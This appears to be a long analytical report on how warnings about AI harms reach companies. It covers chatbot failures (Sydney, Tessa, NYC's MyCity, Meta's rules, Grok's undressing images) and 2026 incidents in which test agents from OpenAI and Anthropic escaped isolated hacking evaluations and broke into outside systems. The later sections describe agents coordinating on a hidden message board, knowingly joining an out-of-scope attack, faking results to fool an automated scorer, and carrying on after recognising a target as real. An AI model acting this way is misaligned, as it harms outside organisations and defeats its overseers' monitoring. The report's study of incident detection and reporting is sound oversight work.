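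OpenAI could supply some of the missing information. Solomon said in March that Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that met them, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The results would show how many other accounts OpenAI had not reported to the police because of the old threshold. However, BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this commitment when asked about the talks.

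Government inquiries have been slow to produce independent findings. On 10 April, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. Less than three weeks later, Solomon said the institute was still working out what it would receive. The institute does not appear to have published any findings by early November.

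British Columbia's privacy commissioner may learn more about what ChatGPT wrote, because the office is examining, among other things, whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced the shooter's behaviour. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the office first asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order.

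British Columbia wants its lawsuit against OpenAI to stay in California. Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, reports the province's argument that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal review, is in the United States. Those records could show whether the reviewers recommended calling the police, and whether anyone told the people responsible for the model what it had said.

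## Warnings from users, staff and the press

Most people who see a chatbot behave badly do not sue. They complain to the company, post a screenshot or tell a journalist, and employees sometimes warn their managers. Five cases with fairly well-dated records, from Microsoft's "Sydney" in 2022 to Grok's sexualised images in 2025 and 2026, only partly support the view that companies ignore these complaints and warnings until a newspaper prints them.

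### A complaint on Microsoft's forum

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes more of the exchange, in which Sydney rejected any criticism and said "I am beyond your feedback".

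Microsoft was testing Sydney for its search engine, Bing. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another forum user who asked the company to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. She presumably couldn't change the chatbot herself and would have had to pass the complaint on, but there is no sign that she did.

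In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of the new Bing, and journalists soon received similar replies. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. According to a longer version of his remark, which a reader posted under a newsletter by the AI critic Gary Marcus, the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). A complaint that the bot was insulting people may not have fitted any of these categories.

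A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that insights from the earlier tests had informed the new Bing. This and Parakhin's account could both be true if the team learned from those tests about accuracy, for example, but not about hostility. The preview's early ratings would not have alarmed anyone either, since 77% of users approved.

On 17 February Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). That was 86 days after the forum post. Microsoft could shorten conversations without changing the underlying model, which was OpenAI's. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions confused the model and that most people found what they wanted within five turns. It later added that its internal tests would not typically have found such long chats. Its tests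 with outside users had found at least one hostile chat, but with an earlier model, so a fix made in November might not have lasted until the launch.

### Operators that did not build their chatbots

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people at risk of eating disorders. In late May 2023, when NEDA was about to close its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell sent the charity screenshots of Tessa giving her weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Michigan Public (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving them.

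This was the fastest of the five responses, and it came after a user's report. But Maxwell also made her account public, less than a week after NEDA's plans for the helpline drew attention to Tessa. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, posted screenshots of similar advice. It is impossible to know whether Maxwell's screenshots would have been enough to prompt this response if she had shared them only in private.

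NEDA blamed Cass, the company that ran Tessa. NEDA told Cheddar that their arrangement did not allow for generative features, which let a chatbot compose new answers instead of choosing from a script. Cass had added them anyway, according to NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, whom Futurism quotes as saying "We were not consulted about that". If so, the first communication failure was that Cass, the developer, did not tell NEDA, the deployer, about the change. NEDA believed it was offering a scripted program, so it had little reason to check for improvised advice. It couldn't rewrite Tessa, but it could switch the chatbot off, and did. Gizmodo noted that outsiders had no way to tell how many of some 2,500 people had received similar answers.

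New York City could also have switched off its MyCity chatbot, which it launched in 2023 to help small businesses and built on Microsoft's cloud platform. On 29 March 2024 the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the bot was advising people to break the law. According to VICE, it told business owners they could take a share of their employees' tips, and landlords how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

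Within four days the city had added a notice telling visitors not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted there were problems, promised to fix them, and argued that the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. He was partly right, because no test covers everything that business owners might ask. But use improves a chatbot only if somebody corrects its mistakes, and the reporters had already published a list of them. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) confirmed that the city had chosen to leave the bot online, and readers who tried it got more bad answers.

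The city had also heard doubts about the project before the story. THE CITY (2024) quoted a recording in which a speaker praised the city's team for working through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down". The speaker did not say what the concerns were, so they may have been unrelated to illegal advice.

The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. In January 2026, 22 months after the first story, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would end it to help close a budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and The Markup (2026) reported that his administration did not yet have a date for taking it down. The reporting probably made the bot an easy choice for cuts, but the decision to end it came only after the city had a new mayor who needed to save money.

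The same division between companies can affect reports from employees. In December 2023 Shane Jones, who worked at Microsoft but not on its image generator, Copilot Designer, reported that users could get round some of the tool's safeguards and produce harmful pictures. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model generated the images. He did, and also published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which he says Microsoft's legal team made him delete. By March 2024 he had written to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, saying he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool. Windows Central quotes him as saying the company "refused that recommendation".

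Sending Jones to OpenAI made some sense, because he agreed that the core problem was in its model. But he also said that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards against many of the images that Copilot Designer produced. If he was right, Microsoft could have added similar safeguards while OpenAI worked on the model. A deployer that refers every complaint to the developer can easily overlook problems it could fix itself.

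### Meta's rules for conversations with children

At Meta, the fault was in the rules staff used to judge the chatbots. A Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* on 14 August 2025, revealed an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. According to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*, Meta acted on some of the passages after Reuters raised concerns. It also called their inclusion an error.

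If a parent had complained about a flirtatious chatbot before then, a reviewer who checked the conversation against this document could have closed the complaint because the chatbot had followed the rules. Further complaints might have ended the same way. Reuters asked about the rules themselves, so its questions were more likely to reach somebody who could rewrite the rules.

An error in such a document should have been hard to miss. In a letter to Meta, Senator Edward Markey cited reports that its legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had reviewed and approved the rules. He also reminded the company that he had already urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley (2025) complained that Meta had retreated only when the rules became public. Markey's earlier warning was about a general danger, while Reuters could point to a specific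 sentence in the rules. Meta could easily delete that sentence, but the deletion doesn't prove that its chatbots then behaved differently.

### Eight months of warnings about Grok

People have complained publicly about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since at least the spring of 2025. On 6 May, *Kenyans on X raise alarm* (Gachie, 2025) described users of the social network X who asked Grok to undress women in photographs. One woman had posted a picture and asked people to edit out her sunglasses. Someone asked Grok to remove her top as well, and it did. On the same day, the technology site 404 Media published *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. Grok generally refused requests for full nudity, but would put a woman in a bikini or lingerie and post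 the result under her photograph.

Fact-checkers at DUBAWA found one altered picture that had 121,700 views by 24 May. In June a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. In August campaigners warned that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized", according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star.

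*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said that these teams had trouble working out which xAI team to contact, even though X and xAI had the same owner. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had only two or three people.

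Someone who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok carried out about 90% of the requests to undress people that this worker saw from the spring onwards. This is one person's recollection, and former employees who talk to reporters are often those who felt ignored. xAI and X did not respond to the Post's questions. If the estimate is roughly right, the people labelling Grok's images could see the problem without outside complaints.

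Meanwhile, the usage figures looked good. Musk favoured a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent with Grok. Users who asked for these pictures mostly got what they wanted, so their behaviour would have counted as a success. The women in the photographs might never have used Grok, so a company that learns from its users' satisfaction could miss the harm done to them.

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It gives a conservative estimate that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign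 group, estimated that there were more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, after finding 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. This second change came 253 days after the stories of 6 May. By then the problem was far larger and governments had become involved. Malaysia's communications regulator, for example, had said it would summon a representative of X, and Fortune (2026) notes that the regulator cited public complaints. Some users' complaints therefore probably helped, through a regulator.

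The earlier coverage may have had some effect. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* mentions that X tweaked Grok after a previous scandal, but doesn't say what changed. The January restrictions were also incomplete, because people could still make such images on Grok's own app and website. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of the 43 prompts in its reporters' second batch. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

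### Whether press coverage works better

The table gives the first dated warning in each case. Earlier ones may exist that nobody published.

| Case | First dated warning | Who received it, and what they could change | Product change | Wait | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Forum post, 23 November 2022 | A support representative, who could only pass it on | Shorter conversations, 17 February 2023 | 86 days | Reports from journalists and testers |
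| Tessa | Screenshots, 29 May 2023 | NEDA, which could withdraw the bot but not rewrite it | Withdrawal, 30 May 2023 | Under a day | A user's report, also made public |
| MyCity | News story, 29 March 2024 | City officials, who could correct or withdraw the bot | Disclaimer by 2 April 2024; closure announced in January 2026 | 4 days; 22 months | News story for the disclaimer; budget for the closure |
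| Meta | Reuters' questions, by mid-August 2025 | Meta, which controlled the rules and the model | Rules changed by 15 August 2025; effect on the chatbots unknown | Unclear, probably short | Reuters' questions |
| Grok | News stories, 6 May 2025 | X and xAI, which between them controlled everything | Restrictions on 8 and 14 January 2026 | 247 and 253 days | Scale of the abuse, and regulators |

Sydney is the only case that allows a direct comparison between the two routes. The forum post led to no visible change in 86 days, whereas Microsoft acted within 17 days of the earliest possible date for news stories about the February preview. But the comparison is biased in favor of the press. By February many more people were using the chatbot, and Microsoft was also studying testers' conversations, so it might have shortened conversations even without press coverage.

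Journalists and ordinary users warned about Grok at about the same time, and neither group got a lasting change for eight months. The MyCity reporters got a disclaimer in four days, but the wrong answers continued. Tessa's operator acted on a user's screenshots within a day. These cases suggest that press coverage is not the deciding factor in how a warning is handled.

How much each organization stood to lose by giving way may explain more. Microsoft's limit affected few conversations, and Meta only had to change a document. New York would have had to abandon a project that its mayor had promoted, and X would have lost a feature that was bringing in users. Tessa fits less neatly, because NEDA gave up the bot just as it was closing its helpline, though a charity for people with eating disorders could hardly defend a chatbot that gave them diet tips. Five cases are too few to settle this,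 and there are no doubt counterexamples.

Like lawsuits and accounts of disasters, news stories leave out most of the warnings that worked. Suppose a company receives 1,000 private reports, quietly fixes the problem in 900 cases and neglects the other 100, and journalists hear about ten of the neglected ones. All ten stories will describe a company that ignored a warning until the press called, although it acted on 90% of the reports. News stories, by contrast, are public whether or not they lead to a fix. So the cases here can show that private warnings sometimes fail, but not that they fail more often than news stories do.

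Press coverage has the clear advantage of bringing in more witnesses. After the first MyCity story, readers put their own questions to the chatbot and found further errors. A support representative with a single puzzling post has no such help, and the post is easily lost. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, and the Sydney complaint survives in an archived copy.

Regulators have begun to examine the reporting channels themselves. In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into Grok that covers how easily people could report illegal content on X and how X handled their reports. In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that xAI, now named SpaceXAI, had by then stopped British users from making pornographic content with the separate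 Grok app.

X has also promised Ofcom that it will review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal material. The targets apply to what people post on X, and X has made no similar promise about reports of problems with Grok itself.

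## Investigations of AI agent incidents

Grok posted its altered pictures under its own name, so anyone who saw one knew which company to complain to. When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers, the people who work there may not know whose agent it was, or even that it was an agent. They may also never have used the developer's products, and so have no support desk or thumbs-down button through which to report it. The developer usually has a detailed record of the agent's actions and written reasoning, but can learn from it only if a person or a program reads it.

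In the best-documented cases, from 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing exceeded their limits and got into other organisations' systems. The companies had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so these cases are a poor guide to how often deployed agents cause this kind of harm. But the victims would have had much the same trouble noticing and tracing a deployed agent.

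### Detection, attribution and notification

Suppose an AI agent run by a developer's customer deletes files on a small firm's server. The firm may blame a faulty disk, so nobody detects the incident. Or it may realise it had an intruder but trace the activity only as far as a rented computer, so it can't attribute the incident to anyone. Or the developer may find the deletion in its logs but fail to notify the firm for a month while it decides what to say.

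Reading the logs would help with detection. Attribution requires evidence that links what the victim saw to the developer's own records. For notification, the developer has to find the right person at the firm and be willing to tell them. This information travels in the opposite direction from a complaint, but it is just as necessary, because the firm may not know to change its passwords until the developer tells it.

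### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its fullest account in a technical report that August.

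Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the company had detected it earlier that week, largely with its own AI. The company had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, about two days after they first got in.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. It still did not know whose agents were responsible. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company could not say which model had powered the agents, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so investigators could at least ask that company, whereas anybody can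 run an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Neither company realised that it held evidence the other needed. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI says nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

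On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

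The victim took about two days to detect the attack, attribution took another week, and notification followed almost at once. The server name might have sped up attribution, depending on when Hugging Face found it and whether anyone there would have recognized it. When OpenAI discovered a flaw in JFrog's software earlier in July, it already knew whom to warn, and it told JFrog within about a day.

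### The earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had received several signals before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unclear |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
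| 5 July | A service that the agents had overloaded failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July |

By early on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Agents were using an internal software service as a message board, through which they later coordinated the attack. The staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew that agents were leaving each other notes there. But OpenAI says that when it dealt with the 5 July failure, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication.

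This is an unusually well-documented case of filtered feedback. It is clear what the message was (agents were coordinating outside their limits), who should have received it (the leaders of incident response) and what they could have done in time (kept the tests closed after 5 July). Most of the chatbot cases lack at least one of these. The response on 5 July repaired the service quickly and sensibly, but it did not change the agents' behaviour, and they soon found another way to leave notes.

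Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, which description is fairer depends on how many similar signals turned out to be harmless. A security tool that watches agents whose job is to hack will presumably raise alerts about hacking all the time, and stopping a test at each one would be impractical. The finding of 5 July was different because by then staff knew that agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to use.

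Stopping the tests that week would have prevented this breach, but it might only have postponed another, because the models would have behaved the same way when testing resumed.

OpenAI had long monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly where its own staff used them for coding, not in research tests like this one. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

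### Anthropic's review of old tests

Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. It eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were part of these incidents.

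The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 85 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed them. Staff took one day to find them once they looked, so the delay had little to do with how hard the evidence was to find.

Nobody had checked whether Claude had attacked outside parties because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, both believed it had no internet access. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular had left the internet accessible after a misunderstanding between the two companies.

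The transcripts contained clear warnings. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real but carried on. In another incident, an unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped. This limited the harm, but the discovery went unnoticed until somebody read the transcript.

The victims sent no warning either. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. In one incident, Claude put harmful code on a public website. The website's own security software removed the code after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems, but there is no sign that anybody traced it to Anthropic.

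Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but a public accident at OpenAI prompted the search. OpenAI's disclosure worked as feedback for Anthropic, much as the first story about New York's chatbot led readers to try it. Aviation accident reports are valuable for the same reason, since they let airlines learn from each other's accidents.

### Comparing the delays

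Two other cases came to light later in 2026. OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident that had occurred during a test in May.

| Case | Event | First known detection | Those affected told | Longest step |
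|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring, by 13 July | 20 July | Attribution, about a week |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic's search of transcripts, 23 to 24 July | 27 July, for two of three | Detection, at least 85 days for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 10 September | Detection, between 44 and 74 days |
| Google | May | Date unclear | Date unclear | Unclear; public confirmation took about four months |

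The Medicare portal's operators were notified between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. Hugging Face was notified within a day and Anthropic's victims within three. The portal's operators could have used that time to check for damage, though a government may be harder to approach than a technology company, and a developer may want to be sure of its facts first. In Google's case, a press report prompted the confirmation, but that does not show when Google's staff first knew.

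Detection was the slowest step in two of the three cases where the dates allow a comparison. The exception was Hugging Face, a technology company with the staff and software to investigate an intruder. A small business or public office would probably do worse. The agents at Hugging Face also took thousands of actions over a weekend, which made them easier to notice than an agent that logged in once and left.

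The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Their delays are still growing, so the true average delay could be considerably longer.

### A framework for analysing agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by researchers at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the possible causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include the training data, the ratings used in training, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
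- Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more permissions than the job needs, or a web page containing false information.
- Cognitive errors are faults in the agent's handling of the task. The framework divides them into observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of an action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my order", and the agent cancels all five of the user's orders. The developer may not have told the agent to check before cancelling (a system factor). The request was ambiguous (a contextual factor), and the agent took it to mean every order (an error of understanding). Each description suggests a different fix, and more than one may be right. The framework uses "cognitive" only as a label for observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent has anything like a human mind.

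Investigators need three kinds of record to choose between such explanations. Activity logs contain the agent's instructions, the outside information it received, its written reasoning and its actions, all timestamped. System documentation identifies the exact version of the model and what had recently changed. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model to rerun events. Tool information covers which tools the agent could use, with what permissions, and which errors occurred. The framework recommends that incident reports include the less sensitive parts of these records and that developers keep the rest for investigators who ask.

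The paper gives an example of what happens without these records. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Outsiders can't tell from public information whether the assistant failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from the user's requests, which would be an error of understanding, or recognised them and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making.

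Public databases rarely help investigators explain why an agent acted as it did. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its AI-generated summary lists the developer, the number of victims, the misconfigured tests and the company's response. An investigator could use the entry to count and categorise the incident, but not to work out why one Claude model stopped and another carried on.

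Investigators also need the records to still exist when they look for them. When the framework appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. Anthropic still had its April test transcripts in July. If a customer's agent had done the same damage and no filter had flagged it, the evidence could have been deleted weeks before anyone looked. Keeping logs longer reduces privacy, and the framework suggests doing so mainly for agents that do riskier work, such as those that can spend a user's money.

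### Applying the framework to Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the framework because outsiders saw many of the records it calls for. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded earlier forms of cheating, and that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. The tests used much lighter standing instructions than the company's products do. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the products' instructions and scaffolding could reduce the tendency to attack outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

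The test conditions made the problem worse. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, which led agents to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, so those that found the message board were among many others using it.

The two incidents involved different cognitive errors. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents it counted as active on the board at the time quickly took part. Their error was in decision-making, so stating the rules more clearly would probably have achieved little. Claude's errors were mostly ones of understanding, because it usually took the real systems to be part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The incidents therefore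 need different fixes, although they look much alike from the victim's side. This analysis relies on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always match the process that produces a model's actions.

METR had unusually good access, though with gaps in each kind of record.

| Record | What METR had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board | Nearly 10% of the agents' activity on the board, and exact times for most actions |
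| System documentation and access | Conversations with nine researchers, and use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Use of the research model that did most of the damage; OpenAI also redacted some details of its training from the published report |
| Tool information | Further datasets on request | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own actions. The examples METR found were all small and obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they hoped to fool an automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler cases. An agent may be able to alter the feedback about itself, whereas a chatbot user can send a mistaken complaint but can't rewrite the company's records. A developer therefore needs at least one set of logs that its agents can't access.

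There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR considered this a serious limitation but thought the work would have been completely infeasible otherwise in the time available. The six days on OpenAI's premises used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided. A regulator without that kind of help would have struggled to do the same work.

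### The questions that METR could not ask

OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions about the models and the test, including one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May message boards and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation.

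A narrow scope has some merit. The Decoder reports that when METR called for independent investigations of agent incidents, it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete, which a company trying to hide something would probably not have done.

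METR could therefore confirm much about what the agents did but almost nothing about how OpenAI handled the warnings. The alert of 27 June falls within the agreed period, but the questions did not cover why staff let the test continue. OpenAI's account is the public's only source on that decision and on the information that did not reach the leaders in July. The account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

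The framework would not have filled this gap, because its list of records is about the agent, including its prompts, reasoning, model versions and tool errors. The list omits the alerts staff received, their messages to managers and the reasons they gave for carrying on. An investigator could collect every item on it and still not know whether anyone had warned the developer. A CAST analysis would cover the staff's decisions, so the two methods would work well together. In this case, the on-call team's notes from 27 June would be a good place to begin.

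## Surveys of reporting channels for researchers

A researcher who finds a flaw in a deployed model can usually report it only through a web form or an email address, though METR has other ways to reach OpenAI. Several groups have studied companies' reporting channels, mostly by reading their published forms and policies.

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They also built their own reporting tool, which gave them some reason to look for problems that a better form could solve.

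### Twelve reporting systems

Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers. Most of the others either belong to security organisations, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, or are public collections, such as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's entry is a proposed framework and does not yet have a form that the public can fill in.

Only 3 of the 12 channels allow anonymous reports. Nine have a way to make a report public, and 8 have a process for sharing it with other organisations. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest, from the American non-profit MITRE, has 53. The developers' four forms differ quite a lot. Two of them run through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that handle security reports for others.

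| Form | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing | Route to publication | Fields (required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 to 20 (5) |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 10 to 12 (8 or 9) |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 7 (4) |
| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Safety incidents | No | No | No | 12 to 15 (6 to 9) |

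Of the four channels, only OpenAI's content form is meant mainly for unsafe answers, and only it lacks both a process for sharing reports and a route to publication. Companies that have a sharing process may not use it much. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

The 49 experts included 14 academics and 9 people from AI developers. Most of the questions were about which fields a form needed, what order they should be in, and how recipients would like to receive the reports. Some security researchers also used early versions of the tool to report real flaws they had already found.

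Longpre and colleagues say that many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but do not say how many. The sample was not random, and most of the people in it worked in North America or Europe. People consulted about flaw reporting probably know more about it than other researchers do, so ignorance of the channels may be even more common than the survey suggests.

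### One report and five problems

The survey identifies five problems with the design of reporting systems. To see where each one arises, suppose a researcher finds that a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a medicine for a small child. The pharmacy built the chatbot on one developer's model, and the researcher gets the same mistake from two other developers' chatbots.

The researcher has to find out where to send the report, a problem called discoverability. The pharmacy has a support desk, the developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and she may never have heard of the organisations that coordinate security warnings between companies. She may also want to stay anonymous or publish her findings later, and the instructions often don't make clear whether she can.

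She then has to work out whether the recipient accepts reports of that kind of flaw. Some reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities (weaknesses that could lead to harm), and others accept only incidents, in which harm has already occurred. If no child has taken the wrong dose, her report may not count as an incident, and a security team may not consider it a vulnerability either. The systems also classify harms differently, so she might have to file the same mistake under "physical harm" in one place and "misinformation" in another.

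The form may not ask for the information the developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location, because different laws may apply. Most systems have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. If the researcher writes just the name, the person who checks the report might try the same question on the developer's website, where the standing instructions differ from the pharmacy's, and get a good answer.

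A longer form could fix this, but the security researchers warned that too many required fields would put people off reporting. Their warning is plausible, although Longpre and colleagues did not measure how many people gave up on each form, so the survey can't show at what length a form starts to deter people.

The fourth problem is coordination. The developer that receives the report may not tell the other two, so the researcher has to enter much the same information in their forms as well. If she stops after the first form, the other two developers may never hear of the flaw.

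The last problem is legal and would not affect a report about medicine. If she had instead found that an image generator produced sexual images of children, possessing the evidence or sending it to the company could be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance about this. Child safety experts wanted such reports to leave out the images and prompts, because otherwise a reporting system could distribute illegal material.

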